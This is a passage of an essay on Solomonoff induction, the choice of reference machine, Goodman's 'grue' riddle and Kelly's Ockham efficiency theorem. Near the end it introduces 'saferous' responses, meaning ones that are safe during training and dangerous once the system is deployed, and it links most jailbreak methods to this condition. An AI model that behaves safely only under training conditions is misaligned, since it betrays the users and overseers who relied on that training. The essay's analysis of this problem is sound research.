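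Let W be a machine with a short instruction for the witch. If a program starts with 0, W prints the output of the witch program. If it starts with 1, W runs the rest on U. The witch now takes 1 bit and the warm nights take 1,001. No string's complexity differs by more than 1,000 bits between U and W, so 1,000 is their invariance constant. But the prior odds are now 2^1000 to 1 in favour of the witch, or about 1 followed by 301 zeros.

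Whoever built W must have looked at the record first, and requiring the village to fix its machine in advance would prevent that. But someone could still add a different instruction without seeing the record: "follow the warm-nights program until the end of the year, and then sour the milk every day." This instruction has the same form as "grue".

To bring the odds of 2^1000 back to even, the village needs 1,000 bits of evidence, which may or may not be hard to get. An observation supplies one bit if it is twice as probable on the true hypothesis as on its rival. The table shows how many observations it takes on average to collect 1,000 bits, if each hypothesis gives fresh milk a fixed probability.

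| Probability of fresh milk on the true hypothesis | Probability on the rival | Average evidence per day (bits) | Days needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Never |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | About 3.5 million |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.03 | About 34,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.53 | About 1,900 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | Unlimited | 1 |

If the witch program predicts with certainty that the milk will be sour tomorrow, one pail of fresh milk refutes it, whatever the prior odds were. But no amount of data can distinguish hypotheses that make the same predictions about all of it, such as two possible goals for an AI system that lead to the same behavior throughout training.

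Definite predictions don't guarantee fast learning either, because a machine can encode many witch hypotheses. Suppose the hypothesis "the witch starts on day n" has a codeword of n bits, for each n from 1 to 1,000, and "there is no witch" has a codeword of 1,000 bits. The codewords can be 0, 10, 110 and so on, with 1,000 ones for "no witch". The weights add up to exactly 1. On day 1, the learner gives sour milk a probability of 1/2. Fresh milk rules out the first witch, but the witch who starts on day 2 then has half of the remaining weight. If the milk stays fresh, the learner therefore still gives sour milk a probability of 1/2 every morning for 1,000 days. It loses one bit a day and 1,000 bits in all, which is exactly the regret bound.

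### How large the constant is in practice

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a reference machine non-arbitrarily. But he expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and concluded that the complexity of a text like *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. Bauwens and colleagues collect some relevant figures. John Tromp designed a very compact language in which a universal program takes 425 bits. Interpreters for more ordinary languages, such as the Pascal interpreters that once fitted into a few kilobytes, suggest constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

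Kolmogorov's reply works well for a long novel, whose complexity presumably runs to millions of bits. It works much less well for choosing between two hypotheses, because that choice depends on the difference between their lengths. If one is 30 bits shorter than the other, a change of a few hundred bits can easily reverse the order. The odds also change exponentially with the size of the shift, so a shift of 425 bits changes them by a factor of about 10^128.

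Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the point about exponents himself. He thought an acceptable constant for such uses would be tens of bits at most, and suggested a way to construct a language that might achieve it. Bauwens and colleagues report that nobody seems to have used his language since.

Bauwens and colleagues also consider using complexity to judge whether a suspicious result is due to chance. Their rule multiplies the result's probability by 2^C, where C is its complexity, to allow for equally simple results that would have looked just as suspicious. A thousand tails in a row, with a complexity of 100 bits, would score 2^(−900), and a few hundred bits either way would hardly matter. But a result that scores 2^(−30), or about one in a billion, stops being surprising if its complexity is 30 bits higher on another reasonable machine. The researchers see no practical hope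 of basing a standard for statistical proof in court on any specific complexity measure.

A stricter definition of a universal machine doesn't narrow the choice of complexity function. We could accept any machine whose complexities are within a constant of the best possible, or require one that can run every other machine's programs after a prefix fixed for each machine. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both definitions allow exactly the same complexity functions.

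Another idea is to average over all universal machines, so that none is privileged. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies learners that give each machine a weight and update the weights as they see more sequences. If the true source has weight h in this average, the learner's total excess loss is at most −log₂ h bits, so its average excess loss per sequence tends to zero. But Young proves that every such average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights for machines. Young accepts that the result depends on these weights, just as ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on the machine.

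### An agent that never finds out

Unlike the passive learner discussed so far, an agent chooses actions that affect what it observes. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI chooses actions that maximise its expected future reward under a universal prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, because the bias of its prior can last forever.

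Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*, which can be built for any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It assigns a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it, an outcome they call "hell". It assigns a weight of ε/2 to an ordinary universal prior, for a small ε.

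While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes their relative weights of 1 to ε. If rewards range from 0 to 1, departing from the policy has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), because only the ordinary part predicts any reward for it. With ε = 0.01, the agent will keep doing nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than a hundredth of the maximum reward.

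In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, a policy that gets a third of the bits right averages 1/3. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to this policy, although tossing a coin would average 1/2. Translation can still be short in one direction, since running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about seven extra bits when ε = 0.01. Those seven bits would cause a learner that only predicts to make a few more mistakes, but they can keep AIXI from ever trying another policy.

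Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that counts reward only over its first m steps. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before they reach the environment, so every action has the same expected reward and every policy is optimal. The choice of machine also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior, because on some machines a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

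There are several replies. Prediction is still safe, in the sense that changing the machine adds only a constant to the number of errors. Even AIXI learns the true value of the policy it follows, though not of policies it never tries. Bayesian agents with a growing horizon learn to act optimally in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent.

One could also make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent eventually reaches near-optimal average performance with any reference machine, but to do so it must sometimes take actions it already expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also meet this standard by falling into a trap where every option is poor, since no agent could do better from there.

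The remaining reply is that the dogmatic machine is unnatural. We could allow only machines that can interpret some standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can interpret with a short program. Leike and Hutter also regard the machines in their examples as unnatural, but they point out that this requirement just moves the choice to the standard machine. Any proposal for a natural machine needs its own defence.

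### Learners that a computer can run

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can calculate its predictions. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that the same is true of any predictor guaranteed to learn every computable sequence. In Sterkenburg's short version, a program runs any given computable predictor and, at each step, outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor never learns it and has a logarithmic loss of at least one bit at every step.

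The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of ones so far + 1)/(number of observations + 2). It starts at 1/2, so we can choose 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we choose 1. The estimate returns to 1/2, and we choose 0 again. Repeating this produces 010101…, the same alternating pattern that defeated a learner who only counted green and blue emeralds.

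Solomonoff's defenders have tried to avoid Putnam's argument by adopting a weaker notion of computability. A program can approximate the Solomonoff prior of a string from below, with estimates that never get worse. But a prediction is a ratio of two such priors, and Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the ratios in this way. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right prediction, but some estimates may be worse than earlier ones, and nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are to the prediction.

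The usual reply to the problem of incomputability is that Solomonoff induction is an ideal, a "gold standard" in Solomonoff's phrase, that real learners can approximate by limiting the number of computing steps. In 2023, Neth posed a dilemma for people who give this reply and also rely on convergence to answer the charge of language dependence. As Sterkenburg summarises it, they cannot use approximation to deal with incomputability and convergence to deal with the choice of machine, because two computable approximations need not converge on each other.

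Laplace's rule shows how this can happen. Suppose that one learner uses only the rule, while another initially splits its weight equally between the rule and the hypothesis that the sequence is 010101… If the data do alternate, the second learner is more than 99.9 percent sure of the next bit after ten observations, while the first never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method, including simple ones like these, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and computing limit.

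A defender could insist that the learner really believes the incomputable prior and uses the approximations only to estimate it. But it is hard to see what would make this true of a physical system, since all its predictions and actions come from processes it can carry out. Alternatively, we could accept only approximations that rule out exactly the same sequences, so that learners who use them would converge. By Putnam's argument, though, these learners would all fail to learn some of the same computable patterns. It may be reasonable to assume that the world does not contain those patterns, but Solomonoff induction was supposed to do without such assumptions.

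I think the dilemma means that convergence doesn't justify ignoring the choice of language in real systems. It doesn't mean that real systems learn badly. A computable learner still has the regret bound relative to every hypothesis it includes, and researchers can still ask whether those hypotheses suit the data.

### Whether brevity does the work

Even if we set computability aside, it isn't clear that the success of Solomonoff induction supports Ockham's razor. Sterkenburg argues that these learners are reliable because of *universal dominance*, which means that, for each hypothesis, the learner's prior gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The proof of the regret bound used only this property. It required each weight w(i) to be greater than zero, but it didn't require shorter hypotheses to have larger weights.

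If we swapped the weights of "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" in a Solomonoff prior, the new prior would still converge on the true probabilities for every computable source. The same would be true if we rearranged the first million weights.

Sterkenburg adds that program length is just one way to describe these priors. In the original definition, a universal machine takes fair coin tosses as input, so a program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). But other random sources, such as a biased coin, can generate the same class of priors, and then a program's probability no longer depends only on its length. He thinks the theory's lesson is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that this is not very deep advice.

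Hutter makes a stronger claim for brevity, that the universal prior leads to better predictions than any other prior over a countable list of hypotheses, in the sense that its bounds are never much worse. If a program can calculate another prior's weights w(i), there is a matching code that describes hypothesis i in about −log₂ w(i) bits, and the reference machine can decode it with a program of some fixed length, c bits. So K(i) is at most about −log₂ w(i) + c. A learner who uses the weights 2^(−K(i)) therefore has a regret bound at most about c bits worse than under w, whichever hypothesis is true.

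This gives short programs a role that Sterkenburg's argument leaves out. Weighting hypotheses by the length of their shortest programs comes within a constant of every computable weighting, which an arbitrary set of positive weights need not do. But the same is true on the machine where the witch has a one-bit program. Her weight of 1/2 there comes from the length of that program, and Hutter's argument applies to that machine as well as to the ordinary one, with a different c.

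## Views that defend a particular language

Even if no preference for short hypotheses works in every language, one can still argue for a particular language. A good argument would favour "green" over "grue" and give some reason to expect green emeralds in 2031. Philosophers have tried to justify a choice of language by appealing to the history of our words, the structure of nature, or the facts of each science. Computer scientists have mostly looked for a natural reference machine or, more recently, for a reason to use the machine they already have.

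### Words with a record

Goodman's own solution was to look at what people have predicted in the past. To *project* a hypothesis is to extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones. A predicate becomes *entrenched* as people project hypotheses that use it. When two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, Goodman tells us to drop the one whose predicates are less entrenched. People have projected hypotheses using "green" far more often than ones using "grue", so we should predict that unexamined emeralds are green.

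The record has to count how often people relied on a predicate, because the two have been equally successful so far.

Goodman attached entrenchment to the class of things a word picks out, so the French "vert" and the clumsy phrase that a speaker of the grue language would use for green things are both as entrenched as "green". Unlike "choose the shortest", his rule therefore selects the same hypothesis whatever language we state the hypotheses in. But the result depends on whose predictions we count. A community that had always projected grue would, by the same rule, predict blue emeralds.

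The usual objection is that entrenchment describes our habits without showing that they are good ones. Goodman more or less accepted this. He thought that we justify rules of induction by their fit with the inferences we accept, and vice versa, and that Hume had shown that no further guarantee is possible. This is a reasonable account of what people do, but it doesn't answer a sceptic who asks why the habit should keep working after T, since "entrenched predicates work until T" fits the record as well as "entrenched predicates work".

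### Kinds and natural properties

Quine, in *Natural Kinds* (1969), held that a predicate is fit for projection if the things it applies to form a kind, meaning roughly that they are similar to one another. Green emeralds are alike in a way that a green emerald and a blue one are not, even if both are grue. We can't define this similarity in logical terms. Quine thought that people are born with a sense of it, and that natural selection favoured those whose sense led to correct predictions. He also thought that science then improves on this sense, for example by no longer classing whales as fish.

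But selection worked only on past cases, so it can't have favoured "green" over "grue". Quine also relied on the theory of evolution, which scientists reached by induction, to explain why induction works. He saw no harm in this because he didn't believe philosophy could justify science from outside it. For a reader who shares that view, his explanation of our preference for "green" is plausible, but it gives no reason for the preference without already assuming induction.

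The philosopher David Lewis based the favoured language on the world itself. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed that a small number of properties, such as mass and charge, are *perfectly natural*. Other properties are less natural if they take longer to define in terms of these. "Green" would need a long definition, and "grue" would need a longer one, containing the definitions of "green" and "blue" as well as a date.

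Lewis needed natural properties partly for his theory of laws, which says that the laws of nature belong to the true system of statements that best combines simplicity with strength. For any complicated system, we can invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the system holds. The single axiom "everything is F" is then as strong as the whole system and as short as an axiom can be. The village used the same trick to give its witch a one-bit program. Lewis blocked the trick in his theory by requiring the axioms to use only words for perfectly natural properties.

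Unlike Goodman's rule, Lewis's doesn't depend on how anyone has used words in the past. If Lewis is right, there is a correct language and the grue speaker isn't using it, but it is hard to find out which language is correct. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that nothing guarantees that the vocabulary of our best science matches the natural properties. A record of good predictions can't show which language is correct either.

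### Facts in place of simplicity

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks the search for one right language is a mistake. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91 °C because some do. The inferences have the same form, but only the first is good, because bismuth is a chemical element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" covers various mixtures. Norton concludes that facts about a subject, rather than any universal rule, license inductions about it.

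On this view, simplicity stands in for such facts. Astronomers who have a few sightings of a new comet fit an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola to them because these are the paths that a body follows under the Sun's gravity, even though a polynomial might look simpler. People who predict tides add up waves whose periods come from the motions of the Sun and the Moon. In both cases, the "simple" curves are those with short descriptions in a language made for the subject, and that language is a good one because of what we know about gravity. A botanist who says that maple leaves are green until autumn is also using the right language for leaves, even though it mentions a time.

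Norton's theory explains why low polynomial degree is a sensible measure in one problem and a disastrous one in another. It would tell a developer to stop asking whether "go right" is simpler than "reach the coin", and to find out what networks of that type usually learn from pictures. Its main difficulty is a regress. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by generalising from samples, and that generalisation needed facts of its own to license it. Norton replies that the facts of different sciences support one another, like the stones of an arch. But a grue-like set of facts, in which elements are uniform only until T, could support itself in the same way and would fit all the same evidence. (Sterkenburg has a different reply to Norton, which draws on statistical learning theory.)

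### The search for a natural machine

In algorithmic information theory, the equivalent of Lewis's project is to find a reference machine without absurd built-in shortcuts. Hutter suggested accepting a machine only if some standard machine U can run its programs with a short interpreter. This rules out W, the village's machine, because its interpreter on U must be at least 1,000 bits long. That interpreter followed by a single 0 is a program that outputs the witch's record on U, and the shortest such program is 1,001 bits long.

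Someone still has to choose U under this suggestion, as Leike and Hutter pointed out. The suggestion may also admit machines that we would want to exclude. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) gives upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters for several bad machines, including the dogmatic machine, which can hold an AIXI agent to a fixed policy forever. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes an interpreter at most as long as the descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and the small number ε combined, plus a constant. "Do nothing" is a very short policy, and the interpreter in the other direction needs only a few bits. A machine that keeps an agent idle can therefore have short interpreters to and from the ordinary machine.

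Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a standard machine. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. W turns into U as soon as it reads a 1, because from then on it treats its input exactly as U does, but turning U into W takes about 1,000 particular bits. He therefore considered a random walk over all universal machines. Each step feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to the machine it has become, avoiding any bit that would make it lose its universality. The walk would presumably spend little time at W. If it settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, averaging over all machines, weighted by those shares, would give a measure of complexity that didn't depend on any one of them.

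Müller proves with an endless series of machines that the walk doesn't settle. M₁ reads one bit and turns into U if the bit is 0, and otherwise into M₂. M₂ reads two bits and turns into U only if both are 0, and otherwise into M₃, and so on. Each machine is universal, since enough zeros always lead back to U, but the chance of turning directly into U falls from 1/2 at M₁ to 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃. The probability of never getting back to U from M₁ is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. Because the walk may never return, the share of time it spends at each machine tends to zero, so there are no weights to use.

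Müller also gives a proof from symmetry, which better explains why the attempt failed. Suppose we swap two output strings throughout, so that every machine that used to print one now prints the other. Universal machines are still universal, and if one machine could imitate another before the swap, its swapped version can imitate the other's swapped version. Weights that depend only on which machines can imitate which must therefore give the two strings the same probability. This applies to any pair of strings, and infinitely many strings can't all have the same positive probability. So full neutrality rules out every prior over infinitely many strings, whereas with four sequences of emerald colours it still allowed one, the prior that never learns.

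We can make the walk settle by restricting it to a suitable set of machines. In one of Müller's examples, all the machines reset to a particular machine whenever a certain string of bits comes up, so the walk keeps returning there. But the weights then depend on which string and machine we choose. If a set works, so does the same set with its outputs renamed. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will leave at least this ambiguity, because the strings are only names for things and we could have chosen different names. This is close to Goodman's argument about "green" and "grue".

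Physics might offer a way to choose among description languages. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it. This measure does not depend on a choice of vocabulary. But Özkural also proposes six alternatives based on energy and action (energy multiplied by time), and these measures need not all rank hypotheses in the same order. He admits that because the universe is the lowest-level computer possible, knowledge about everyday problems has to come from a separate memory bank. According to Özkural, Solomonoff himself had found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

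If the choice of machine is arbitrary, perhaps a learner could adjust it as it goes. In *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world*, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) treat Ockham's razor as an instruction rather than a claim about the world. Short programs can't be good ones on every machine, so they tell the learner to find a machine on which both the environment and good policies for acting in it have short programs. Their procedure generalises expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities from a model and refitting the model to the estimates.

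This would probably help a learner that faces many related problems, because it could give short names to steps that recur. But it can't provide the first bias. A machine with a short word for "green" and one with a short word for "grue" make the emeralds seen before T equally easy to describe, so the learner needs an earlier preference between machines. Young's result about averages applies here too, since a weighting of machines amounts to another machine. Sterkenburg accepts that someone may find a good independent argument for a most natural machine, but says such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

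### Accessibility from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that an absolute notion of simplicity can't be defended. They replace it with *accessibility*, an idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A prediction method is accessible if we could plausibly come to use it. "Always predict 1" is accessible because it is simple, and a standard machine-learning package is accessible because somebody has already written it. A program that contains next year's sporting results is inaccessible, however well it would predict them, so a learner shouldn't be criticized for doing worse than such a program.

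Ebtekar and colleagues measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. We could specify *Hamlet* by its full text, by a compressed file, by a one-line command that downloads it, or by the words "Text of Hamlet" if the reader has memorised the play. Which of these works depends on what the reader already has. A person's *information vantage point* is all the information they have. For an AI program that works through a command line, this includes the stored files, the installed software and whatever the program can reach over the network.

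Formally, the vantage point is a universal machine U together with an infinite string q that holds all this information. The learner does Solomonoff induction as before, except that programs can look things up in q and their length is measured given q. Its prior is written M^q.

Now consider a rival predictor with program p. The *algorithmic mutual information* between p and the data, written MI^q(p : x), is the number of bits by which the learner's loss on x would fall if it could read p as well as q. Their Theorem 3 states that, for all data x and every rival p,

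(learner's loss on x) − (rival's loss on x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on U. In other words, a rival can do much better than the learner only if its program already contains information about the data that the learner doesn't have.

The proof has two steps. First, a learner that could read p would do at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, because it could run p. Second, letting it read q as well would make it worse by at most another constant. So the rival's advantage over the actual learner is at most what the actual learner would gain by reading p, which is the mutual information.

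This improves on the older regret bound, which grows with the whole length of the rival's program. If that program contained an enormous file of random numbers unrelated to the data, the older bound would be useless, but the mutual information would still be small.

A second theorem limits how much of the missing information anyone can expect to create. If a short program r generates the rival's program p, using q and any number of coin tosses, the expected mutual information between p and the data is at most the length of r plus a constant. An engineer who designs a rival from the same starting point can therefore expect to gain very little. Ebtekar and colleagues assume here that the engineer's thinking is computable.

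### A case with two functions

The earlier function on the numbers from 0 to 18 gives a small example. The learner sees the outputs for the inputs 4, 8 and 11 and then for the other inputs, starting with 0. Suppose it considers only f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). Its program for f₂ has to contain the numbers 4, 8 and 11. Each takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 bits, so let us say that this program is 13 bits longer. (We can ignore the constants, although on a real machine they could easily exceed 13 bits.)

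The prior odds are then 2¹³, or 8,192, to 1 in favour of f₁. The three observations don't change these odds, so the learner gives f(0) = 0 a probability of 8,192/8,193. If the true function is f₁, the learner loses almost nothing. If it is f₂, then f(0) is 9, and the learner loses log₂ 8,193, or about 13 bits, on that observation and nothing afterwards.

A rival that predicts f₂ from the beginning loses nothing if f₂ is true, and the learner's regret against it is 13 bits. If the learner could have read the rival's program, it would have lost almost nothing too, so the mutual information is also 13 bits and the regret exactly equals the theorem's limit. The rival won because its program contained the numbers 4, 8 and 11 before any data came in. If f₁ is true, those numbers are useless to the learner and the rival fails completely.

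A second learner has always used the notation y* = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). Its q contains the conversion rule, so its program for f₂ is "y* = x", and its program for f₁ is the longer one, by 13 bits.

| True function | Value of f(0) | Loss of the learner with ordinary notation | Loss of the learner with starred notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.0002 bits | 13 bits |
| f₂ | 9 | 13 bits | 0.0002 bits |

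Theorem 3 holds for both learners. Relative to the second learner, a rival that predicts f₁ has 13 bits of information about the data if f₁ is true.

### Whose language it is

Accessibility doesn't remove the privileged language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we could build a finite store of information q into the machine itself, and their method would then be ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. They add that the machine should be the learner's own. They also justify the razor differently, by claiming that no predictor we could actually obtain would do much better. They don't claim that short hypotheses are likely to be true, and they say we can't be sure the world has any structure at all.

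They suggest choosing a machine U that everyone could agree on, perhaps one close to physics, and argue that the choice matters little because anybody who prefers another language can keep an interpreter for it in q. This seems right, though it leaves some arbitrariness in the choice of U, as Hutter's short interpreters did. Most of the arbitrariness is in q, which a learner doesn't choose the way a theorist chooses a machine, because q is the information the learner already has.

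If "grue" really is basic in everything a grue speaker has learned, then predicting blue emeralds is the best use of her information, and nobody in her position could expect to do better. The theorem gives no grounds to call her irrational, but it doesn't imply that the emeralds will be blue.

One objection to the learner with the starred notation is that the notation probably came from someone who had already seen which inputs came up. The rule y* = x fits the observations only if the notation was built around the three inputs that were observed. There are 969 ways to choose three inputs from 19, so someone who built such a notation beforehand would have had a 1 in 969 chance of choosing the right three. This objection doesn't work against "grue", because a version of "grue" with any future date fits everything we have observed so far.

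In our language, picking out one day in the next century takes about 15 bits, so a person with no information about T should find each particular grue hypothesis much less accessible than "green". Ebtekar and colleagues give a similar argument about a learner that has seen a long run of zeros. A predictor must encode the run's length to switch to 1 just when the run ends, so the learner's probability for a 1 tends to zero as the run gets longer. A grue speaker, however, already has T in her vocabulary. She may have it for a good reason, such as a geologist's warning about the deposits that miners will reach in 2030, in which case we should ask her about it. It may instead be an accident of her upbringing, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases until the emeralds are observed.

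That result about zeros also depends on treating the run as data. If the learner instead puts the run in q as background and starts with no data, its probability for a 1 never falls below a fixed positive level, however long the run was. The same past emeralds can therefore lead to different predictions, depending on whether the learner treats them as data or as background.

Pooling information doesn't settle the matter in favour of "green" either. If the two learners in the table combine their stores, each notation can be specified with a pointer, which might be one bit long. The combined learner will lose only about one bit whichever function is true, far less than 13, but it will consider f₁ and f₂ equally probable. Ebtekar and colleagues say that access to all known languages resolves the question of which one to adopt. It does if the aim is to limit regret, but it can weaken a preference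 for f₁. Our own libraries contain Goodman's book, so we can also specify "grue" with a short pointer.

The guarantee covers log loss, where a learner can hedge by spreading its probabilities. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which the learner is wrong every time, while one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Neither rule contains appreciable information about the sequence, so the bound fails. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences occur naturally, but they have no theorem for this case. Another limit is that real systems can only approximate M^q, which brings back Neth's dilemma.

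Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety with the word "saferous". Given any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding once people use the system, a response is saferous if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Developers who train a model on safe responses have therefore also trained it on saferous ones. Most methods of tricking language models into misbehaving can be seen as introducing such a condition.

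They also suggest using the ideal learner as a diagnostic. Image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake from the same information, a better algorithm won't help, and the developers need to supply whatever makes the right answer obvious to them. If M^q would avoid the mistake, the algorithm is at fault. The test has to use the classifier's q. For an untrained network, this might contain little more than basic computing operations, and for a pretrained one it could include the training data or the weights. Developers who find "reach the coin" the more natural rule are using their own q, which includes their long experience of games in which coins were worth collecting.

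## Kelly's theorem that preferring simplicity minimizes changes of mind

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a guarantee about predictions, whereas Kevin Kelly, of Carnegie Mellon University, is concerned with finding the true theory. He argues that preferring simpler theories minimizes changes of mind in the worst case, even if the truth is complex.

### A thermometer with no mercury

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares Ockham's razor to a broken thermometer. We can learn the temperature from a working thermometer because its reading changes with the temperature. The razor favors the simple theory whether the truth is simple or complex, so we can't learn from it which is the case.

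Kelly thinks the usual defences of the razor don't avoid this problem. Simple theories may be easier to test and may explain more, but a complex truth would lack these virtues, so it is wishful thinking to infer that a theory is true because it has them. A Bayesian can give simple theories a higher prior probability, but that assumes what the defence is supposed to show.

A subtler Bayesian argument appears to start from equal priors. Suppose a simple theory can be true in only one way, and a complex theory in ten ways. To be fair to both, we give each theory a prior of 1/2, so each way for the complex theory to be true gets 1/20. If the data rule out all but one of those ten ways, the simple theory is ten times as probable as its remaining rival, although both fit the data equally well. Kelly replies that we could just as fairly give each of the eleven ways a prior of 1/11, and then the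 simple theory is never more probable than the complex one. The example of the two emeralds raised the same difficulty, because treating sequences equally and treating totals equally led to different priors.

Eventual convergence does not justify preferring simplicity either, because a Solomonoff prior would also converge if the weights of "green" and "grue" were swapped. Kelly compares the appeal to convergence to crediting a flat tyre for getting you to work because you can mend it.

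Kelly therefore asks whether preferring simplicity could do more than lead to the truth eventually, even if it can't indicate what the truth is. An analogy is a lost driver who asks a resident of a small town for the way home. The resident doesn't know where the driver lives, and sends everyone to the highway. A driver who ignores her and takes the back roads will eventually have to turn round, drive back through the town and take the highway. Following her advice avoids that U-turn, even if the highway entrance is in the opposite direction from the driver's home.

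### Effects that may appear late

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, turns this story into a theorem. An example of the setting, from his 2005 paper, is a machine that emits particles at irregular intervals. The learner knows that the machine will emit only finitely many, but not how many or when, and must work out the total. Each day, the learner either gives a number or declines to answer, which Kelly writes as "?". The learner solves the problem if, whatever the true number is, it eventually settles on that number for good. It can never be certain that it has done so, because another particle might still appear.

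The particles are examples of what Kelly calls *effects*. An effect that exists may take arbitrarily long to appear, and one that doesn't exist never appears. Once an effect has appeared, it stays in the data.

The terms of an equation can also be effects. Suppose the true law is y = 3 + 0.001x and our instruments measure y to within 0.01. For x between 0 and 5, every reading is compatible with y = 3. Better instruments would detect the slope, but they would still miss a small enough one. Kelly applies the same idea to causal links, which show up as correlations, and to particle physics, where an effect is a reaction that violates a proposed conservation law.

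The answer to the general question is the set of all effects that will ever appear. The simplest answer compatible with the data is the set of effects seen so far. A learner follows Ockham's razor, in Kelly's sense, if it gives only that answer or "?". It is *stalwart* if, once it has given the simplest answer, it keeps that answer as long as no other answer becomes the simplest. Below, "Ockham learner" means a learner that does both.

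In some problems, two answers are equally simple. Suppose the machine emits red and blue particles, and we can hear one rattling inside but can't see its colour. Under Kelly's razor, the learner should answer "?" and wait, because a learner who guesses red would have to take it back if a blue particle came out.

### What an inquiry costs

Kelly counts three things against a method: the number of wrong answers, the number of retractions and the times of the retractions. A *retraction* is giving up an answer, whether for another answer or for "?". Moving from "?" to an answer isn't a retraction.

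Kelly makes only comparisons that don't depend on how many wrong answers are as bad as one retraction. One record is at least as good as another if it has no more wrong answers, and if we can match each of its retractions with a different retraction on the other record that came at the same time or later. For example, two wrong answers and a retraction on day 3 are better than four wrong answers and retractions on days 2 and 5.

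Some philosophers object that retractions are a practical nuisance and have nothing to do with whether a belief is justified. Kelly answers that scientists take a retracted paper as a sign that something went wrong. Others say that changes of mind are a sign of progress. Kelly agrees that science can't avoid them all, but replies that this excuses only the necessary ones.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, connect retractions with knowledge. If true information could still make you give up a belief, that belief isn't knowledge, even if it's true. They infer that the more retractions a learner has ahead of it, the further it is from knowledge. They also use this idea to explain why a learner should make an unavoidable retraction early.

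Kelly's 2005 paper also argues by induction that changes of mind matter. A claim is verifiable if a learner can reach the truth about it with at most one change of mind, by saying "no" until the proof arrives and then "yes". Nearly everyone accepts that verifiability matters to knowledge, so being one change of mind away from the truth matters. Being two changes away is being one change away from a position that matters, so it matters too, and so on for any number. The argument leaves open how much changes of mind matter compared with, say, predicting well.

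### Worst cases within each class

An Ockham learner doesn't do best in every possible world. If a learner guesses, before seeing any particles, that there will be one, and a single particle arrives the next day, the guess was right from the start. An Ockham learner would have said "zero" and then had to retract it.

Comparing the learners' worst cases over all worlds doesn't help either, because no learner has an upper limit on its retractions. The machine could emit any finite number of particles, and each could force another retraction.

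Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare sorting programs. Lists can be any length, so no program has a longest possible running time. Computer scientists therefore compare each program's longest running time on lists of the same length. Kelly likewise groups worlds by how many effects are still to come. If e is the data so far, the class C_e(n) contains every world that is compatible with e and has exactly n further effects. He then compares the learners' worst cases within each class.

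Since a learner cannot change its past answers, Kelly compares it only with rivals that also solve the problem and have given the same answers so far. A learner is *efficient* if its worst case in every class is at least as good as that of every such rival. It is *strongly beaten* if some such rival has a better worst case in every nonempty class.

Kelly's theorem concerns any learner that solves the problem of finding all the effects. For any data e, these three statements are equivalent:

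1. From e onward, the learner gives only the simplest answer compatible with the data or "?", and keeps the simplest answer while it stays simplest.
2. From e onward, the learner is always efficient.
3. From e onward, the learner is never strongly beaten.

So there is no middle ground between being an Ockham learner and being strongly beaten at some point.

### Zero, one and two particles

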